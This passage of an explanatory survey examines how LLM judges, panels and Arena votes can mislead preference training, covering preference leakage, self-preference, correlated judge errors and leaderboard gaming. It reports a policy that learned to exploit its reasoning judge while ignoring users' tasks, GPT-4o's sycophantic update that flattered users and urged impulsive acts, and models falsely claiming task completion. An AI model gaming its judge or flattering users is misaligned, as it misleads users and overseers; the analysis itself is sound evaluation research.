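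Averaged over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, but those two may still have judged unfairly. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it misses any error they share, as does a comparison of reward models fitted to split data. To see which judges favoured their own students, the researchers had three annotators compare answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to the annotators' majority, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

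Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Link between the judge and the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
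| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The leakage was almost as strong after an extra generation of students. It was much weaker when the judge had only labelled pairs for DPO, perhaps because a choice between two answers carries less of the judge's style than a full answer does. This case is the closest to ordinary preference training, so its figure of 5.2% is the most relevant here, but it comes from one pair of students and is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. It also leaves out any error that GPT-4o and Gemini share.

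The gap between 23.6% and 5.2% casts some doubt on the comparison by Sharma and colleagues. A judge that favours models trained on its answers more than models trained on its labels would make imitation look better than preference training. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated judge would show how much of imitation's advantage remains.

The judges could not reliably identify which answers came from their own students. GPT-4o, for example, was right 52.0% of the time when choosing between two answers. But a small classifier trained on the answers identified which of the three students had written one 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain detectable traces of the teachers. These traces were partly stylistic, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style in a later run cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite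 answer, such as those in mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

The effect of leakage on published rankings is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, with a leaderboard based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which had been trained on the output of GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The shift is small and the sample is very small, but few developers publish enough about their training data to allow a larger sample.

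### Self-preference and family preference

A judge may also favour answers it wrote. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models judging news summaries tended to prefer their own summaries, and linked this to the models' ability to recognize their own text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that this and later studies lacked a proper baseline.

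A model that writes better summaries than its rivals ought to prefer its own, so that preference alone doesn't show bias. Later studies therefore looked only at cases where an independent check had found the judge's own answer to be worse. But those are also the questions that the judge handled badly. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem will probably struggle to tell which of two solutions is right, and may choose its own wrong answer about half the time by guessing.

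Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and asked the judge again. Let $s_J(x, A, B)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $A$ over answer $B$ to question $x$. Self-preference is then the average of

$$s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own inferior answer, $o_K$ is the other model's, and $o_R$ is the better answer that both are up against. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning. That looks like bias until one sees that it gave other models' wrong answers almost the same chance, only 0.3 points less.

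The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries used in the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'. These reversals depend on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior. Some larger models kept a clear bias. For example, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU by 23 points.

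So most of the original effect seems to be poor judgement, not favouritism. This is only mildly reassuring to a developer, because a judge can share a policy's errors without favouring itself. If Llama-3.1-8B is the judge and the policy fails on the same questions, the policy will still win about a third of the comparisons it should lose.

Awuni and colleagues studied a broader effect, in which a judge favours other models from its own family. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers.

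The obvious calculation compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others, but this confuses bias with quality. Suppose the support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how strong the candidates are in general and $\gamma_{jc}$ is anything peculiar to that combination of judge and candidate. Both sets of terms sum to zero over the four candidate families, so the other three average −1/3 of whatever the judge's own family $f$ has. The obvious calculation therefore gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which is high for any strong family. Holding the candidate fixed and comparing judges removes $b_f$ and leaves $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

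The correction changes Qwen's estimated preference for its own family from 16.0 points to 7.6, and Yi's from −0.4 to 7.6. Qwen candidates, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. The corrected preference was 3.4 points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 on average. Adding human verdicts on quality, for the subset of pairs on which two annotators agreed, did not reduce the effect. However, the annotators often disagreed, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

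Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues warn that this is not a causal estimate. They also tested only four model families, all open-weight, on English prompts.

The average lift is larger than most gaps between adjacent models at the top of AlpacaEval, where the median gap among the top ten was about one point. Family preference should distort comparisons most when such closely ranked models come from different developers. If a Qwen judge compares a trained Qwen policy with the same policy before training, much of the lift should cancel because both sets of answers come from the judge's own family. Preference leakage would not cancel, because only the trained version has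 learned from the judge.

### Three judges and one bad policy

A developer who doubts the judge used in training might have a stronger judge evaluate the model too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this check is, with a design like the one Gao and colleagues used for reward models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers, and it rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its ratings.

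Some of the smaller judges, the non-reasoning judges, learned to give a rating straight away, while the reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train policies by reinforcement learning, starting from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge then rated the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts held out from training.

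Training against non-reasoning judges led to the usual overoptimization. Most policies eventually received the maximum rating from the judge used to train them, while their gold ratings rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold rating and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold ratings kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Both the training score and the gold score ended high, which was a success by the standard of the 2022 experiments.

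The researchers then read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The answers consistently failed to do what the user had asked. The policy had instead learned to produce text that earned high ratings. The gold judge's instructions already included rules against this kind of exploitation, and several attempts to strengthen them made no difference.

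The policy did just as well with a judge that was not used to train it. Liu and colleagues tested it on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers instead of rating them one at a time. In creative writing it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by exploiting the judge. Policies that started from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark.

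A developer who saw only the scores would have seen the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 agree. But if answers that ignore the task win about 90% of comparisons under GPT-4.1, a win has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The reasoning is the same as for human evaluators who approve wrong answers. A win would turn even odds into at most about 53 to 47.

Two variations on the experiment suggest why the gold judge failed to catch the problem. Reasoning judges trained without imitating the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it a little less on ordinary answers, and policies trained with them overoptimized in the usual way, with falling gold ratings. In the other variation, a non-reasoning judge was given scoring guidelines that the gold judge had written for each prompt. Its agreement with the gold judge was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 89.3 for the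 best reasoning judge. Policies trained with it still overoptimized, so agreement on ordinary answers did not predict how the gold judge would rate a policy.

A plausible explanation is that the small judge learned the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so anything that exploited the small judge exploited the large one too. In the shared-error model, the correlation between the two judges' errors was close to 1 on the answers that mattered. Liu and colleagues accurately describe the reasoning judges as more effective under the gold judge's evaluation, but the gold judge gave top marks to a useless policy.

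It is less clear why GPT-4.1 was also vulnerable. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may have more in common than two judges chosen at random, and a judge from another company might have been less vulnerable. Liu and colleagues recommend against relying on a single judge or benchmark, and suggest combining several judges as one possible remedy.

### How many votes a panel contains

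Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tasks were natural language inference, in which the judge decides, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

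If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has correlation $\varphi$, the variance of their average error is $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\varphi\big)$. The average of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. On MNLI, the first of three inference datasets, the average correlation was 0.391, so

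$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A hundred such judges would still not be worth three independent ones.

Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the nine judges kept their individual error patterns, including their difficulties with harder items, but otherwise erred independently:

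| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel fell between 7 and 22 points short of the prediction, and its best member alone would have done better on three of the four tasks. A developer would need correct labels to know which member that was. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

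Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem of correlated errors. On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93. A developer who avoids judges from the policy's own family may reduce family preference but still have a panel whose members make the same mistakes.

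Human votes were more independent than model votes in Kohli's comparison. Ten human labels per MNLI item were worth 5.79 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. At that correlation, nine people would be worth about 5.5 votes, compared with 2.18 for the nine models. But the human estimate comes from labels sampled from each item's overall distribution, and it treats all annotators as interchangeable. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so errors that most people make are not counted. The comparison is good evidence that the models share errors that most people do not make, but it can't show how many errors people share with one another.

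Most of these tasks also differ somewhat from judging open-ended answers. RewardBench is the closest, since the judge picks the better of two answers, but each pair has a known correct choice. Kohli notes that correlations may differ for open-ended writing. They could easily be higher, since a judge has less to base its decision on than in a problem with a definite answer, but in any case 2.18 shouldn't be treated as a constant for every panel.

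The effective number also doesn't measure how much error the panel shares with the training signal. Suppose one of the nine models had supplied the training reward and the other eight evaluated the policy. If each evaluator's errors have a correlation of 0.391 with the training model's, and all variances are equal, the shared-error model implies that about 28% of the gain each evaluator measures is not real. Averaging the eight scores doesn't reduce that share, because the average has the same covariance with the training model's error as each evaluator's score does.

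## Public leaderboards and user ratings

In Kohli's comparison, people's errors were much less correlated with one another than the judge models' errors were. A developer might therefore hope to avoid shared errors by having thousands of strangers judge the policy. The best-known website for this is Arena, formerly LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

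### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, chosen by the platform and labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better model, declaring a tie or rejecting both. Visitors learn the models' names only after they vote.

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

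$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

This is the scale of Elo ratings in chess. A lead of 174 points equals one point on the reward scale used earlier, which gives a 73% chance of winning. A lead of 17 points gives a 52.4% chance.

A plain win rate would overstate the strength of a model that faced weak opponents. Bradley-Terry scores adjust for opponents' strength and can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that the method requires representative comparisons under constant conditions, and a chain of opponents linking every model to every other. Conditions on Arena have changed. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena had also almost stopped sampling 205 of its 243 public models, so many older scores reflect a different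 mix of prompts from newer ones.

Arena nevertheless looked like an unusually independent test. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced it, analysed more than 240,000 votes and found the prompts diverse enough to tell models apart. A model's developer does not hire the voters, instruct them or write their prompts. Voters can't be swayed by a famous name, and new prompts arrive every day, so a model can't simply memorize the test. Voters also know what they meant by their own prompts, which InstructGPT's labelers had to guess.

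That last advantage does not help voters judge facts, because people who ask a question in earnest usually don't know the answer. The voters were independent of the developer's labelers but could still make the same mistakes. Developers have since found several ways to use the Arena itself in training.

### Training on Arena data

Arena votes are preference comparisons, so developers can train on them. Wen and colleagues did this with one of their reward models for the reading task. Companies with models on the site also see the prompts that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues used records of about 2 million comparisons and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, to estimate how much of this data each company received. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

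"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when very similar prompts were counted.

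To measure how much this data helps, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, for the same number of steps, varying only how many of the training examples came from Arena. They tested the three resulting models on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from Arena, using GPT-4o to choose between each model's answers and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions unrelated to Arena.

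| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled but the exam results did not improve, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed benchmark with a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's score with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the objection is fair because a correlation across existing models may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. If the Arena examples included answers by OpenAI's models, GPT-4o may also have favoured their style, which would be preference leakage.

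The MMLU results are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they look, because learning to handle ordinary requests better would be a real improvement but would hardly help with multiple-choice exams. The experiment shows that Arena data can bring a large gain on Arena-like prompts that does not carry over to exam knowledge. It does not show whether the answers to those prompts became more correct or only more appealing to the judge.

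In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues, a group that included several of Arena's founders, ran an experiment with human voters. They used DPO to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 8,000 prompts, with a different reward model for each version. For each prompt, the reward model chose among 16 of the policy's own answers. They then put the nine models on Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

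The untrained model scored 1178, and the nine trained ones scored between 1172 and 1216. Four of the trained models did no better than the untrained one, so optimizing a reward model did not guarantee approval. The highest score corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against the untrained model. The best predictor of a policy's score was how often its reward model agreed with individual Arena votes. The reward model's ability to pick correct answers was a weaker predictor.

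Two reward models from the InternLM2 family illustrate the difference. The larger one picked the correct answer 63% of the time, against 60% for the smaller one, but agreed slightly less often with Arena votes on hard prompts. The policy trained with the larger model scored 1173, and the one trained with the smaller model scored 1204. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the overall pattern. A developer who wants a high Arena score would do better with a reward model that matches Arena votes, even if another is better at picking correct answers.

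### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also exploit Arena votes without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publishes scores only for models that become available to the public. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

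Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be too high. Suppose each measured score is the true score $s$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest score stays below $s + t\sigma$ only if all 27 scores do, which has probability $\Phi(t)^{27}$, where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. This probability reaches one half at $t = 1.95$. The average of the highest score is slightly further out:

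$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = s + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\, t\, \varphi(t)\, \Phi(t)^{26}\, dt \approx s + 2.0\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the standard normal density. The published score is therefore about two standard errors above the truth on average.

In an even contest with $n$ votes and no ties, the standard error of an Arena score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 2.0 standard errors, or 13 points, enough to turn an even match into a 52% win rate. The gain is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated, for example because they met the same opponents. A correlation of $r$ between any two errors multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.4 standard errors.

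Singh and colleagues simulated much larger effects, but their paper reports gains of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20 variants, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, and somewhat less if some votes are ties, so Arena's estimate is about what chance alone would produce.

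The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. But a company that publishes only the higher score still gains 17 points without changing the model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

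According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, so they may well have been almost equally good. The result casts more doubt on small leads than on the whole ranking.

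Arena's main defence is that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is true when the variants are equally good, because new voters have no reason to favour the one that scored highest by chance. But variants usually differ, and new voters will also reward any differences that please them without improving the answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the variants' long-run Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that half the variance comes from quality and half from mere appeal. If each test has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 45 points above average. Its score will fall by about 9 points when new votes are collected. Of the remaining 36 points, 18 reflect better answers and 18 reflect appeal, but collecting more votes won't distinguish the two.

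In its reply, Arena argued that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Both claims are reasonable if the best model is the one that people prefer. If votes are instead a proxy for some other quality, private testing is a form of optimizing for voter approval.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It noted that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but winning scores would still be inflated because every company could pick its luckiest and most appealing variant.

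### Llama 4 Maverick and the voters' taste

Some of what appeals to Arena voters is easy to imitate. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that scores answers by their length. On hard Arena prompts, it agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The best combination of judge models reached only 68.6%. On questions with known answers, the length baseline preferred the correct answer 46% of the time, which is below chance. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had already begun to offer scores adjusted for length and formatting.

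In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers noticed the version on Arena was not the one they could download. The Arena entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement to TechCrunch that AINews reproduced, a Meta spokesperson called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena."

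LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) observed that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it would update its rules and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. AINews reported that the unmodified model then performed worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

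As heise online noted, Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labelled its experimental version as optimized for conversation. The score did measure what voters thought of that version, but it was misleading because readers could easily mistake it for the score of the model Meta had released.

The gap between the versions suggests that conversational tuning can greatly improve a model's ranking, but it is not a clean measure of the effect. Meta did not explain in its statement how it tuned the experimental version, which may have differed from the released one in other ways. Neither company confirmed in its statement that Meta picked this version from the 27 private variants. Voters may also have had good reasons to prefer some of the longer answers, but someone would have to check the answers rather than the votes to find out.

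### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also collect ratings in their own products. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in both training and testing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

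OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

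OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the combined model on stored sets of tasks, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI says its measures from such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Expert testers at OpenAI also try each new model by hand before release. Some reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no specific test for it. The update had good test results, and the company released it despite a few testers' concerns because the trial users had responded well.

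The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, use of the model and feedback from users had shown that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

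Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback, but in its first account it said it was changing how it used that feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

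OpenAI's decision to launch the update looks doubtful even without hindsight. Suppose, for illustration, that trial users like 90% of real improvements and 90% of updates that mainly flatter them. A good trial result then gives no evidence about which kind of update OpenAI had. If expert testers feel uneasy about 20% of real improvements and 60% of flattering updates, their unease triples the odds that the update is the flattering kind. Testers' vague impressions can therefore be better evidence of flattery than precise trial results, because they depend more on whether the update flatters users.

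This case is nearly circular because OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then took encouragement from trials in which users' approval was a main measure. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns differ from thumbs-up ratings, but they too can improve when a model tells people what they want to hear.

Shared signals do not explain the whole failure. The offline evaluations did not depend on thumbs ratings from trial users, yet they also failed to detect the problem, because none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. Users also helped to reveal the fault after release. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of flattery after a weekend, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ratings of single answers would not capture that change, whether OpenAI collected them for training or for testing.

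Neither account gives the figures needed to settle how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI does not report the weight of the new signal, the size or length of the A/B tests, or the results on each measure. It also gives no sycophancy scores for the old and new models, and no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. It says only that the changes "may have" played a part and that feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The case is good evidence that approval in a trial can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on approval caused the fault.

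### Arena and its customers in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A company that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. These rules should reduce the effect of lucky scores and prevent a repeat of the confusion over Maverick.

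Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want to release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The 2026 policy does neither. Arena also still gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

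In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences", and that it earned its revenue from evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses. By June, Arena reported annualized revenue of $100 million and a total of more than 82 million votes. If a company improves its model with Arena feedback and the model then rises on Arena, the rise mainly confirms that the company used the feedback successfully. This business does not make the votes dishonest, and better information about users may well lead to better models.

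In July 2026, Arena also began to replace some of the voters with a reward model. Its AutoEval system, trained on millions of Arena votes, scores a new model until enough people have voted on it. Arena tested the system on models released after April 2026 and found that its scores had a ranking correlation above 0.98 with those from live voting. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool.

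Shortlisting models with AutoEval would be best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of single answers. Choosing among a few dozen models is much weaker selection than choosing among 60,000 answers, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the scores need not collapse. But the high correlation shows only that AutoEval predicts Arena votes well. If it has learned the voters' preference for long answers, a company that uses it for shortlisting will select for length before anyone votes.

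The same month, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena extracts claims that can be verified on the web, checks each with several verifiers, and gives the results a default weight of 25% alongside the votes. It reports that it has labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. These checks could catch the wrong date in the Paris answer even if every voter had missed it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checks are very pedantic and may not always match what is most useful to people.

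Arena's *Product Changelog* lists an Alignment Index added in October 2026. According to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, the index examines whether models take actions that users did not request, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have completed a task. A voter who reads only a model's confident final message could easily miss a false claim of completion and vote for the response.

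## Checks that are independent of the preference signal

Arena's fact-checks and its Alignment Index measure something other than which answer voters like, which is promising but does not guarantee independent evidence. A check is useful if its result would probably have been different had training raised only approval. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if quality improved with how probable it is if only approval rose, therefore has to be far from 1. In the earlier examples, the ratio was about 1.06 for a high win rate and 4.5 for an expert who looked up dates.

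A noisy check can still pass this test. Suppose the shared-error model has all variances at 1, and we add an evaluator whose errors are three times as large as the reward model's but unrelated to them. Its score for a single answer is nearly useless, but its average score over many answers rises by as much as quality does, because unrelated errors cancel. If another evaluator's errors are as small as the reward model's but have a correlation of 0.8 with them, 44% of the gain it reports is not a gain in quality, however many answers it scores. A developer who has to choose between the two should usually prefer the noisier evaluator and use a larger sample.

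A check can also lose its independence if a developer trains on it or keeps whichever version of the policy does best on it, because the check then becomes part of the training signal. The two easiest unit tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from a good benchmark, but once they were used as the reward, passing them was poor evidence that a program was correct.

### What the main kinds of check share with training

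Tasks with verifiable answers share the least with preference training, because a program can check the answers without judging which response is better. Wen and colleagues had known answers to check against, so they could see that approval rose while correctness did not. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, uses programs to check whether a model has followed specific instructions, mostly about format. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found that IFEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.919 with Arena's. No other single benchmark in their comparison had a higher correlation, including those that use a judge model.

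That correlation covers models of very different ability, and stronger models tend to do better at everything, so it may not hold among models that differ mainly in their preference training. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) studied preference-training methods whose developers cite win rates as evidence of better alignment. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, they report that judge models' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment from a large collection of benchmarks.

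Verifiable tasks have limited coverage, since a test of arithmetic or formatting misses much of what preference tuning changes. Developers now also train models on verifiable rewards, and those models must be tested on tasks they were not trained on.

Experts with time and sources can judge open-ended answers, and if they consult the sources, their judgements are largely independent of those of hurried raters. Expert evaluation is expensive, and the expense recurs. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of language models with expert judgement on executives' decisions, defends human evaluation as the best method for such tasks but notes that another group of experts would produce somewhat different numbers. It also notes that once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model to the comparison means repeating the whole study. A developer who evaluates a new version every few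 weeks can't do that each time.

Later outcomes for users can reveal errors that nobody noticed when reading the answer. A developer could give half its customers the new policy at random and count how many programs in each group still run a month later. That count doesn't depend on how convincing the code looked. Other outcomes, such as how many customers come back, are closer to approval, so a flattering policy may score well on them for the same reason that it won comparisons. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a milder form of this problem, since users may tire of flattery but may never discover a false date.

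An evaluator fitted to separate preference data, such as the Autorater that Pace and colleagues used, still reflects the same annotator habits as the training signal. For example, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets the researchers used, so neither held-out ratings from that dataset nor GPT-4 as a judge would be independent of the training preferences.

Behavioural tests check what a policy does, without asking which answer is better. For example, a tester can ask for the capital of France twice, once neutrally and once as a user who is sure it is Lyon, and record whether the policy changes its answer. This separates the two hypotheses well, because a policy that had learned to please would fail more often and one that had become more accurate would fail less often. But like training, these tests are limited by what the developer thinks of. OpenAI's evaluations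 before the GPT-4o update included tests of behaviour, but none for sycophancy. Many behavioural tests also require grading free-form answers, and using a judge model for this reintroduces the judge's errors.

### Taking length out of the win rate

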